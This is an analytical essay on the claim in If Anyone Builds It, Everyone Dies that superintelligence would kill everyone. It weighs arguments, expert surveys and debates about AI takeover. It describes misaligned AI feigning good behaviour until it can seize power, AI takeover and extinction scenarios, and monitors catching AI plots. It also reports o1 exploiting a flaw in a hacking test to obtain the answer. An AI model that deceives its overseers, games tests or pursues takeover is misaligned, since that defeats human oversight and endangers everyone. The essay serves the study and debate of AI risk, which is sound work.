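# "Everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die": the literal-extinction claim of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

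## What the sentence says and on what conditions

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses humans at every kind of mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky has written about smarter-than-human AI for more than twenty years and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which studies how to make such an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Soares, MIRI's president, worked at Microsoft and Google before entering the field over a decade ago.

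The book is an extended defence of one sentence, which holds that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly "the present understanding of AI". Yudkowsky and Soares expect readers to take this for rhetoric, so they add: "We do not mean that as hyperbole. We are not exaggerating for effect." They call the claim the most direct extrapolation from current evidence and from how institutions now behave around AI. They also write that "the situation is not hopeless", because no superintelligence exists yet and people can still prevent its creation.

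"Any company or group" means that it doesn't matter who builds the AI. A careful laboratory would get the same result as a reckless army, since on this view neither would control what it had built. Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book on the forum LessWrong, admits that "current techniques" is slightly unclear and takes it to cover any AI that engineers "grow" more than "craft". Such AI comes from opaque training, where nobody can guess with decent confidence how capable the next system will be or how it will handle unusual cases. "The present understanding of AI" is a separate condition. If researchers learned to read the inner workings of these systems well enough to predict the next generation, that condition would no longer hold and the sentence would not apply. "Everyone, everywhere" means literal extinction, with no survivors.

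The sentence is therefore a conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares assert that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence. They do not predict that anyone will build it, and they wrote the book to prevent that. They give no date either. On a page of the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they separate easy predictions from hard ones and put timing among the hard ones. They compare this to the case of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would be ready for testing in six years. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in 2021 expected the first truly general AI in 2049, a year later in 2037, and a year after that in 2033.

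The sentence would be false if somebody built a superintelligence by roughly present methods, with roughly present understanding, and people went on living. Even a few thousand survivors in a reserve would refute it, however bad their lives. A worldwide ban, a new way of building AI, or a permanent stall in progress would not make it false. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, loosens the word "will" a little by saying that the title does not express "complete certitude" and comparing it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Support for the claim has to come from argument rather than experiment, since a trial that confirmed it would leave no one to record the result.

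### The argument behind it

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a compact version of the case. The argument is a chain, and the conclusion needs every link:

1. AI can go far beyond human ability.
2. An AI that capable will pursue goals.
3. Present training methods will not give it the goals its developers intend.
4. Humans would lose a conflict with it.
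5. Nobody would survive the loss.

The easiest of these to accept is that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing to beating any human player in three days. MIRI notes that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, whereas connecting ten times as many chips can give an AI ten times the computing power. Lawfare, in its account of the book, adds that companies could use AI to automate AI research, and that no law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones.

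A system can pursue a goal, in MIRI's sense, without having feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has neither, but whatever its opponent does, it adjusts its play to keep working towards a win. Long, complicated tasks in the real world involve repeated obstacles, and a system must be just as persistent to finish them. AI companies are trying to build such systems because they are useful.

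According to MIRI, a modern AI's goals come from training rather than being written in by engineers. A training algorithm adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, which can leave the network pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal. Similarly, natural selection for offspring left humans with a taste for sugar and fat that now draws them to junk food. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended. Tests may miss the difference because even a badly misaligned AI has reason to behave well until it has a real chance of seizing power.

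Conflict would follow because more resources and more control help with almost any goal, and humans could interfere by switching the AI off or building a rival. MIRI suggests picturing the AI as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which amounts to about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down, but still expects humans to lose as an eleventh-century army would lose to a modern one.

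The argument up to this point leads to an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not anyone dies. Only the last step leads to literal extinction. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans and would use the planet in ways they cannot survive, with no more malice than a builder feels towards the crabgrass on a construction site. A reader can accept the earlier steps and still doubt this one, for instance because sparing people might take very little of such an AI's resources.

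### Earlier wordings

Yudkowsky had published nearly the same sentence two and a half years before the book. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he explained why in TIME on 29 March. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, he wrote that if somebody creates an AI of superhuman intelligence in "anything remotely like the current circumstances", the "most likely result" is the death of "literally everyone on Earth". The book changes "most likely" to "will" and narrows "circumstances" to techniques and understanding. The article also states the claim with fewer qualifications: "If we actually do this, we are all going to die."

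Two months later, hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a much weaker claim, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the statement in full on the day it appeared, 30 May 2023. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares also signed, and the book's website opens with the letter. But the statement gives no probability and no conditions, so a person who puts the danger at one in a hundred could sign it in good faith. The signatures show that many experts take extinction seriously as a possibility, but they are no evidence that those experts accept the book's sentence.

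MIRI's essay comes closest to the book. It describes extinction as the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. It also reports that, without an aggressive policy response soon, MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%". This is a stronger claim than the book's conditional because it also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence.

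### The condition about techniques

The book's title drops both conditions. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, thinks this hides a gap in the argument. Shlegeris, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, is "quite sympathetic" to something like the sentence with its conditions. But he objects that the book switches between that sentence and the title, even though getting from the sentence to the title takes an extra premise.

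The argument could assume that the world will look much as it does now when superintelligence arrives, either because it arrives soon or because weaker AIs change little beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot rely on that assumption because they decline to give dates. They need to hold that the outcome will be the same even if the world changes a great deal. Shlegeris believes that this is their view and finds almost no support for it in the book. For example, superintelligence might be decades away, and fairly powerful AIs might be in use for years before it. Researchers would by then have watched many AIs do unintended and visibly harmful things. Critics in the comments under MIRI's essay add that AIs of roughly human ability could do safety research, serve as test subjects for studying misalignment, and help guard against stronger systems.

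The length of such a period is disputed. MIRI's essay says that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon after. A commenter who otherwise defended the essay conceded that this was hyperbole. The commenter noted that chess programs comparable to human players existed in the mid-1960s but took some forty years to become seriously superhuman, and that Go programs took about eight.

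Raemon answers that the "it" in the title already includes the conditions. On this reading, ten more years or a far bigger training run would change nothing so long as engineers still grow their AIs by opaque training, and if they stop, there is nothing left to disagree about. Soares does state the conditions when he speaks. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI will kill us all, he began, "If we build it using anything remotely like modern methods". This is a fair defence of the title as shorthand, but it does not supply the missing premise, because developers could keep growing AIs while learning a good deal about how to do it safely, and "remotely like" leaves unclear how much learning would be enough.

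Yudkowsky addresses the premise itself in the comments under *The Problem*, giving the best reply to the objection so far. He imagines a city raising a dragon. Its keepers can learn as much as they like from a baby too weak to hurt anyone, but at some point they must apply those lessons, correctly and for the first time, to an adult that can burn the city down. That moment still comes if the dragon takes a decade to mature instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners. Yudkowsky then gives illustrative numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between AIs too weak to take over and AIs strong enough to do so. Researchers spot early signs of twelve, and foresee and deliberately study six more. Nobody foresees the remaining six, and if those changes cause a third of the safeguards to fail, everyone dies.

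The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the same point with real machines. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in the early 1990s, three days before it was due in orbit, probably because propellant vapour had leaked and built up over eleven months in space. Engineers had earlier probes to learn from and could test on the ground, but no test reproduced those eleven months. Engineers could repair the Viking 1 lander's software by radio until a 1982 repair overwrote the software that pointed its antenna.

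Shlegeris accepts that no plan removes all the risk, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on a stronger claim, that lessons from weak AIs will probably fail when people apply them to strong ones. Plenty of things do carry over to new conditions; a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Shlegeris thinks a great deal depends on when AIs start plotting. If they start well before they are capable of winning, researchers can catch them and try out remedies. If they start only long after they have surpassed humans, then for a while humans have very able assistants that are not plotting. Another commenter questioned the arithmetic, since safeguards can back one another up and a single monitor that catches a plot may be enough.

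I don't see how the space probes settle this, and neither side's analogy can, since Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update.

 

The dragon argument shows that time alone removes none of the danger. Anyone who relies on practice with weaker AIs must still take a step that nobody can rehearse. The argument does not show that this step almost always fails, which "will die" requires.

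Shlegeris also questions the sentence with its conditions in place, because the arguments that an AI will have alien goals and conspire against people are much stronger for a mind vastly beyond the human range than for one that is barely superhuman, and the book's definition seems to include both. Raemon avoids the problem by taking "it" to mean an AI smart enough to confidently defeat humanity. But human defeat then follows from the definition, and the sentence covers fewer of the AIs that somebody might build.

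Shlegeris would endorse a weaker claim, that it is unclear whether humanity will survive. In this view, there are several ways humanity might prevent an AI takeover, but none is certain to work, and many depend on every company with a dangerous model taking competent precautions.

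## Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe: the choice of words

Whether humanity survives an AI takeover depends partly on what counts as survival. Writers on AI risk describe the worst outcomes with words such as "extinction", "disempowerment" and "catastrophe", and a person can accept a claim made with one of these words while rejecting the same claim made with another. The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", is about extinction, the narrowest of these terms.

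Literal extinction leaves no survivors. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. A mass-casualty catastrophe kills a large share of people, which forecasters often define as at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

Existential catastrophe is a philosopher's term. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, wanted a category for disasters that humanity could never recover from, whether or not they killed everyone. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The category includes "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, and "crunches", which leave people alive but permanently stop their development. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later gave a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's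 longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms it could take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation continues but has little or no value.

Literal extinction is always a mass-casualty catastrophe and nearly always an existential one. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) makes an exception for our replacement by beings as intelligent and as capable of feeling as humans, which need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Bostrom's definition allows a similar exception, since an AI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth. An existential catastrophe can also leave billions of people alive. Permanent disempowerment would usually be an existential catastrophe, but a war that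 killed a tenth of humanity usually would not, because the survivors could rebuild.

The table applies these definitions to some hard cases.

| Outcome | Would the central sentence be true? | Would it be an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand people survive | No | Yes, unless they recover |
| An AI keeps a healthy population in an enclosure for good | No | Yes, on most views |
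| An AI alters living people without their consent | No, if they remain the same people | Probably |
| An AI copies willing people's minds into computers and their bodies die | Only if a copy is not the person | Probably not, if the copies live well |
| An AI does the same by force | Only if a copy is not the person | Depends on the copies' lives and freedom |
| Humans live comfortably but never regain power | No | Disputed |
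| Humans live under an AI for centuries, then die out | Unclear | Yes, probably from the takeover onwards |

Being kept in an enclosure is less comforting than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would keep people as pets. *The title is reasonable* paraphrases their further point that humans keep dogs, not wolves, so an AI that did keep people might transform them in a similar way to how humans changed wolves through breeding.

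Consent matters a great deal to how bad an outcome is, but it doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. Suppose an AI scans every brain, runs the minds on computers and destroys the bodies. Whether people volunteered or were forced, nobody has died if a copy of a person is still that person, and everyone has died if a copy is only a replica.

The last case in the table is unclear because Yudkowsky and Soares set no deadline for the deaths. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the world for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They want to place the catastrophe at the start of the regime, because people lost their future then. Similarly, if a long AI takeover ended in extinction, the claim that everyone will die would eventually come true, but not in the way a reader of the title expects.

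### How the definition changes the numbers

Surveys often combine these outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A researcher who answered 5% may have been thinking almost entirely of extinction or hardly of it at all, so the answer is only an upper limit on that person's estimate of the probability of extinction.

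Another 655 respondents answered the same question about the next hundred years, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reports that mean as a "14.4% extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment, which the question also covered. Yet the review itself later warns that people use "doom" for existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

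Wording also affected the answers of a third group, in which 661 researchers gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcomes. That is only one of the ways AI advances could cause them, so the median should have been lower than for AI advances in general, but it was higher, at 10%. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure, as is the fact that only 15% of the researchers invited took part.

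These questions also differ from the book's central claim, which assumes that somebody has built superintelligence. In a separate question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. Their median probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5%. But high-level machine intelligence need not be superintelligence, so even this figure is not an estimate of the probability that the book's claim is true.

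The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined catastrophe and extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. This definition of extinction is looser than the book's wording, because a population of 4,000 would count as extinction in the tournament but would contradict the book's claim that everyone will die.

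| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The stricter outcome cut the experts' figure to a quarter and the superforecasters' to less than a fifth.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows an even larger effect. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics worked through their disagreement in April and May 2023. Existential catastrophe was defined as extinction, or at least a million years with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median probability of this by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. For the death of more than 60% of humans within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. For a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including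 large falls in population and very low well-being, they were 40% and 30%.

Much of the disagreement disappears in that last comparison. Some of the change comes from the longer period rather than the definition, but the sceptics were plainly not confident that AI would turn out well. The strict definition also leaves out a lot, since AIs could rule two billion people forever, with a large economy, without causing what it counts as an existential catastrophe.

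All of these results are dated. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has changed a great deal since the researchers answered in 2023.

Newer surveys have not isolated literal extinction either. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Most respondents had chosen to work on such dangers, so they are likely to be more worried than AI researchers in general.

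Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These figures are closer to the book's subject because they depend on how capable AI becomes, but a catastrophe of this size could leave more than seven billion people alive.

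### Why Yudkowsky and Soares chose the strongest wording

Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die because they believe it, and because they think softer language has helped to hide the danger. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares argued that many people are alarmed in private but afraid of sounding alarmist. One of his examples was Geoffrey Hinton, who has publicly given at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. By Soares's account, Hinton has also said that his own figure is nearer 50% and that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Soares also contrasted the 5 to 25% that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given on podcasts with Amodei's milder testimony to Congress.

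Soares compared the situation to the story of the emperor with no clothes. Everyone waits for somebody else to speak, and the silence makes the worry look eccentric. The book is meant to break the silence, as the child does in the story. If he is right, each expert's hedging misleads the public about what experts as a group believe. But the examples support stating one's own estimate frankly, which for many of these people would mean saying "perhaps" or "one in four".

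Raemon's *The title is reasonable* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares spent about eight years toning down their public language because others told them they were bad at public relations. They concluded that this had failed and that the AI race had become more dangerous in the meantime. MIRI now tries to say plainly what it believes, partly because few others are saying it. It also hopes to earn a reputation for candour, which it would lose if people suspected it of adjusting its beliefs for an audience.

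Raemon defends the title against the charge of exaggeration by pointing to years of consistent writing, which show that Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally. Raemon then imagines a 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all". Raemon thinks its claim would have been false, because nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But its writers could reasonably have believed it, and criticising them over the survivors would have been pedantic if civilisation was going to be ruined anyway. Raemon also thinks that an uncompromising wing can help moderates, who can distance themselves from calls for a total shutdown while asking for serious international coordination.

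Clarity is another argument for "dies". Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend "extinction risk" over "existential risk" wherever it fits, because everyone understands it. "Disempowerment" is harder to define. One person at the 2026 summit asked how much control most people have over how they spend their time even today.

Soares (2026) has since used a softer form of the claim in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writing that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". This is close to Yudkowsky's wording in TIME in 2023 and need not be a retreat, since the book's supplement had already disclaimed complete certainty. Soares adds that a "slightly weaker" view, at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence, has gone mainstream among AI researchers. The difference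 is larger than "slightly" suggests, because a person who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction has good reason to be frightened but still expects people to survive.

### The case against it

The title puts some readers off the book. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, found it so "hyperbolic" that it "immediately ruled it out", and read a free copy only after repeated recommendations. Williams also objects to the text, where Yudkowsky and Soares boast that they have not "taken refuge" in words such as "maybe" and "possibly". Williams reads this as a refusal to consider that they might be wrong. Williams sees strong reasons to slow AI down, but thinks that talk of universal annihilation polarises an already difficult political discussion.

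Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, makes a related point in the comments under Raemon's post. Nanda thinks the book is probably good on balance and that Yudkowsky and Soares are acting reasonably given their beliefs. But Nanda reads them as defending a probability of death above 98%, and says a claim of more than 20% would be far easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions. Critics can dispute the higher figure without addressing the lower one.

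Raemon puts 60% on everyone dying if somebody builds superintelligence, and 80% on a result that is "unrecoverably catastrophic". By these estimates, some people survive in a quarter of the catastrophic outcomes, which the word "dies" in the title does not cover. A title saying that everyone loses would cover them, and Raemon considers a similar one. Asked whether it would have been better, Raemon answers "maybe" and then gives reasons for speaking plainly.

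I think the critics are right that the case for stopping does not depend on literal extinction, because an 80% chance of permanent ruin would be more than enough reason not to build superintelligence. By putting extinction in the title, Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers to treat a good argument that some people would survive as a good argument for going ahead. They sincerely believe the claim, so they aren't exaggerating, but the title still has this disadvantage.

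There is little evidence on whether the wording persuades people. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book at Harvard, followed by a longer conversation in which the physics teacher Greg Kestin raised objections, and by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and the rest did not change them. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the fifteen raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none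 raised them.

So a blunt case did not put this audience off. But they had chosen to attend a talk on a book with this title, and anyone who reacted as Williams first did would not have come. There was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. They cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The word "extinction" evidently doesn't put most voters off, at least when they are asked only whether reducing the risk should be a priority. To learn whether "everyone dies" works better than "everyone loses", researchers would have to randomly assign people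 to get the same argument under one title or the other, whereas everyone at Harvard heard the same talk.

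## From takeover to the death of everyone

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) responds to the objection that an AI with no grudge against people would leave them alone after it had taken over and they could no longer resist. The last step of the book's argument uses the same reasoning.

### An AI that does not care

Soares assumes an AI that is indifferent to humans and has goals that more matter and energy would help it reach. As Yudkowsky put it earlier, people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also store energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hadn't checked the calculation for years. The Sun holds vastly more energy, but an AI could use both, because it can take anything that yields more energy than it takes to collect.

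An AI might surround the Sun with energy collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and Earth would freeze. This would be deadlier than burning people for fuel, and it would not involve attacking anyone. As Soares put it on Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disputes much of the 2023 post in its comments, thinks a more ordinary version is more likely, in which factories multiply so fast that their by-products wreck the climate.

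Soares argues that a superintelligence would have a separate reason to kill people, since they could build a rival. Humans alone might be no threat to it, but they would have just shown that they can make a superintelligence, and the next one might have different goals. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching clever opponents forever.

Fear of a rival is a weak motive for killing everyone once the takeover is complete. One commenter points out that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with keeping the human alive. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The motive is stronger for an AI that is only slightly ahead of humanity and does not yet have the resources for such guards.

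### Why trade would not protect people for long

People might survive a takeover by being useful to the AI. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, which Soares was partly answering, argues that even very weak creatures can have something to sell. It estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, probably less than a human cleaner would charge.

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a result from economics, seems to support this hope. Yudkowsky explains the law with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia makes everything faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

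| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both save time, even though Sylvania is worse at making either product.

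The calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist, and leaves out whether Freedonia would gain more by seizing Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky's counterexample is horses, which could still end up at the glue factory after cars arrived because their work no longer paid for their hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about wages. The law shows which workers should do which tasks to maximise output, but doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on. Soares adds that an AI would stop trading with people as soon as it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

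Two economic models describe the period before that. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI vastly stronger than humans would not necessarily cause catastrophe. Its cases range from an AI that humans can still punish, through one that must compete with rival AIs for what humans produce, to one with no rivals. The worst case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity.

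*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that rely on humans to restore them after failures. If people prefer to restore the AIs that treat them well, treating people well can help an AI's lineage survive. The effect weakens as AIs learn to restore themselves or become too numerous for people to look after. A sufficiently independent AI population can keep growing while the human population shrinks. Dependence may therefore protect people for a while, but AIs that had taken over and could run their own factories would depend on people very little, so Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument about trade.

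### The price of sparing Earth

Another common hope is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky answers with a calculation. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, about 150 billion metres. Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres. The share of sunlight that reaches Earth is therefore

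πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under half a billionth. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would give up that share of its income. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault will not give $77 to a stranger merely because he would hardly notice the loss.

Yudkowsky says the analogy is narrow. It is consistent with Arnault giving to charity, and Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to. But whether he spends the money depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on how rich he is. Yudkowsky also gives a figure that makes the energy needed for human survival look even smaller. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

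The example assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky argues that companies want persistent AIs and would replace one that was content with a single solar panel. He cites OpenAI's o1, which in 2024 took a hacking test whose target had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system, started the target itself and made it print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but it is far from showing that an AI would want all the sunlight.

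Christiano accepts that an AI would give up some resources by sparing people, and guesses the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth of all it could ever obtain. Most of that loss would come from delay rather than from forgone sunlight. Keeping Earth habitable might slow an AI's expansion by about a month, and in that time a few distant galaxies would move out of reach as the universe expands.

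Keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a faint preference for doing so could be enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they doubt exist. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too, and sees many ways in which one might care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI cares this much, but not one as low as 10%.

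Overall, Christiano thinks a takeover is "reasonably likely" to involve billions of deaths, with a chance nearer 50% than 99%. Extinction would include billions of deaths, so his estimate for it can be no higher. He thinks the deaths are less likely to result from indifference than from AIs at war with one another grabbing resources people need, a weak AI killing to secure its takeover, or an AI wanting something incompatible with human life, such as to turn Earth into a data centre.

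Soares replies that he expects a single AI to pull ahead too quickly for long wars over resources. He considers it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing the originals. He grants that his post covers only an indifferent AI, and that the case for "everyone dies" also requires the premise that AIs will not care about people at all. He thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving all of alignment. He admits he has thought little about exactly what would happen to people, because losing the rest of the universe matters more to him.

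### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to estimate the probabilities of these outcomes. He agrees with Soares that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he finds it implausible that extinction is overwhelmingly likely, because AIs might keep people alive for several reasons.

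He puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motivation to do so at about 85%. That motivation might still fail, for any of three reasons:

- The AI is so impatient that a month's delay seems very costly.
- Several AIs are racing one another, and any that stopped to protect people would lose a large part of its share.
- The AI never gets round to it, much as large organisations neglect cheap, minor aims.

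Greenblatt gives these failures a combined chance of about 20%, so a small motivation exists and is enough in roughly 70% of cases (0.85 × 0.8). He raises this figure slightly because some AIs might care a good deal about people and others might not want rapid expansion. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

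| Cause, given an AI takeover | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or transform them | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including attempts to hold on to power | 5% |
| Total | about 25% |

In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. This adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so about half of all people die in expectation.

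His definition of death is broad. It includes changing people into someone very different without their informed consent, and copying their minds into computers if they would object even after thinking it over. "Extinction" means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If an AI rewired every brain in this way, that outcome would count towards his 25%, though it might not make the book's sentence true.

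Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic "very speculative". He thinks the answer should have little effect on what people do, since a takeover would be terrible whether the chance of extinction was 10% or 90%. He later raised his estimates in the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, to perhaps 35% for mass death from industrial expansion and perhaps 25% for something like extinction. If the 25% also refers to expansion alone, as the context suggests, his total becomes about a third.

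Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on someone offering the AI something in return for sparing people. This could be aliens it meets in space, or parties it can never contact. The second case is called acausal trade, where each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, a civilisation that kept control of its own AIs might reward AIs that it predicts would have been merciful. In the comments, Greenblatt gives only a 35% chance that, without such a trade, AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

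A reader who gives these deals no weight gets a much higher probability of extinction. Replacing the 85% with 35% cuts the chance that concern saves people from expansion to about 30%. If everyone dies in three-fifths of the remaining cases, as in Greenblatt's original figures, expansion alone causes extinction about 40% of the time. The other causes bring the total to nearly 50%.

Commenters also argued over whether the takeover itself would involve mass killing. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Several people replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might see only opponents. He answered that killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI might do better to build up power slowly. But the more AIs try to take over, the more likely at least one of them would gain from mass killing.

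### A small budget or nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss slight concern in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the book's online supplement. They mostly doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from everything in their training data. But for argument's sake they suppose an AI has millions or billions of preferences and gives a millionth or a billionth of the universe to one for "free people getting what they want". They still expect a bad result, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one and the phrase has many meanings. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or edit them to suit its taste, as humans might edit parasites out of nature.

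Of these examples, only the fatal wish clearly kills everyone; people ruled by outdated values are still alive. The page therefore makes a strong case that slight concern rarely leaves people alive and free, but a weaker case that everyone dies, as the book's title says. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to start down this path at all. On another page, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they "mostly" expect a superintelligence to just kill people. The most plausible survival story they know is that an AI sells its records of humanity to distant aliens, who run digital copies in a kind of zoo. It would then be debatable whether "everyone died" was technically true.

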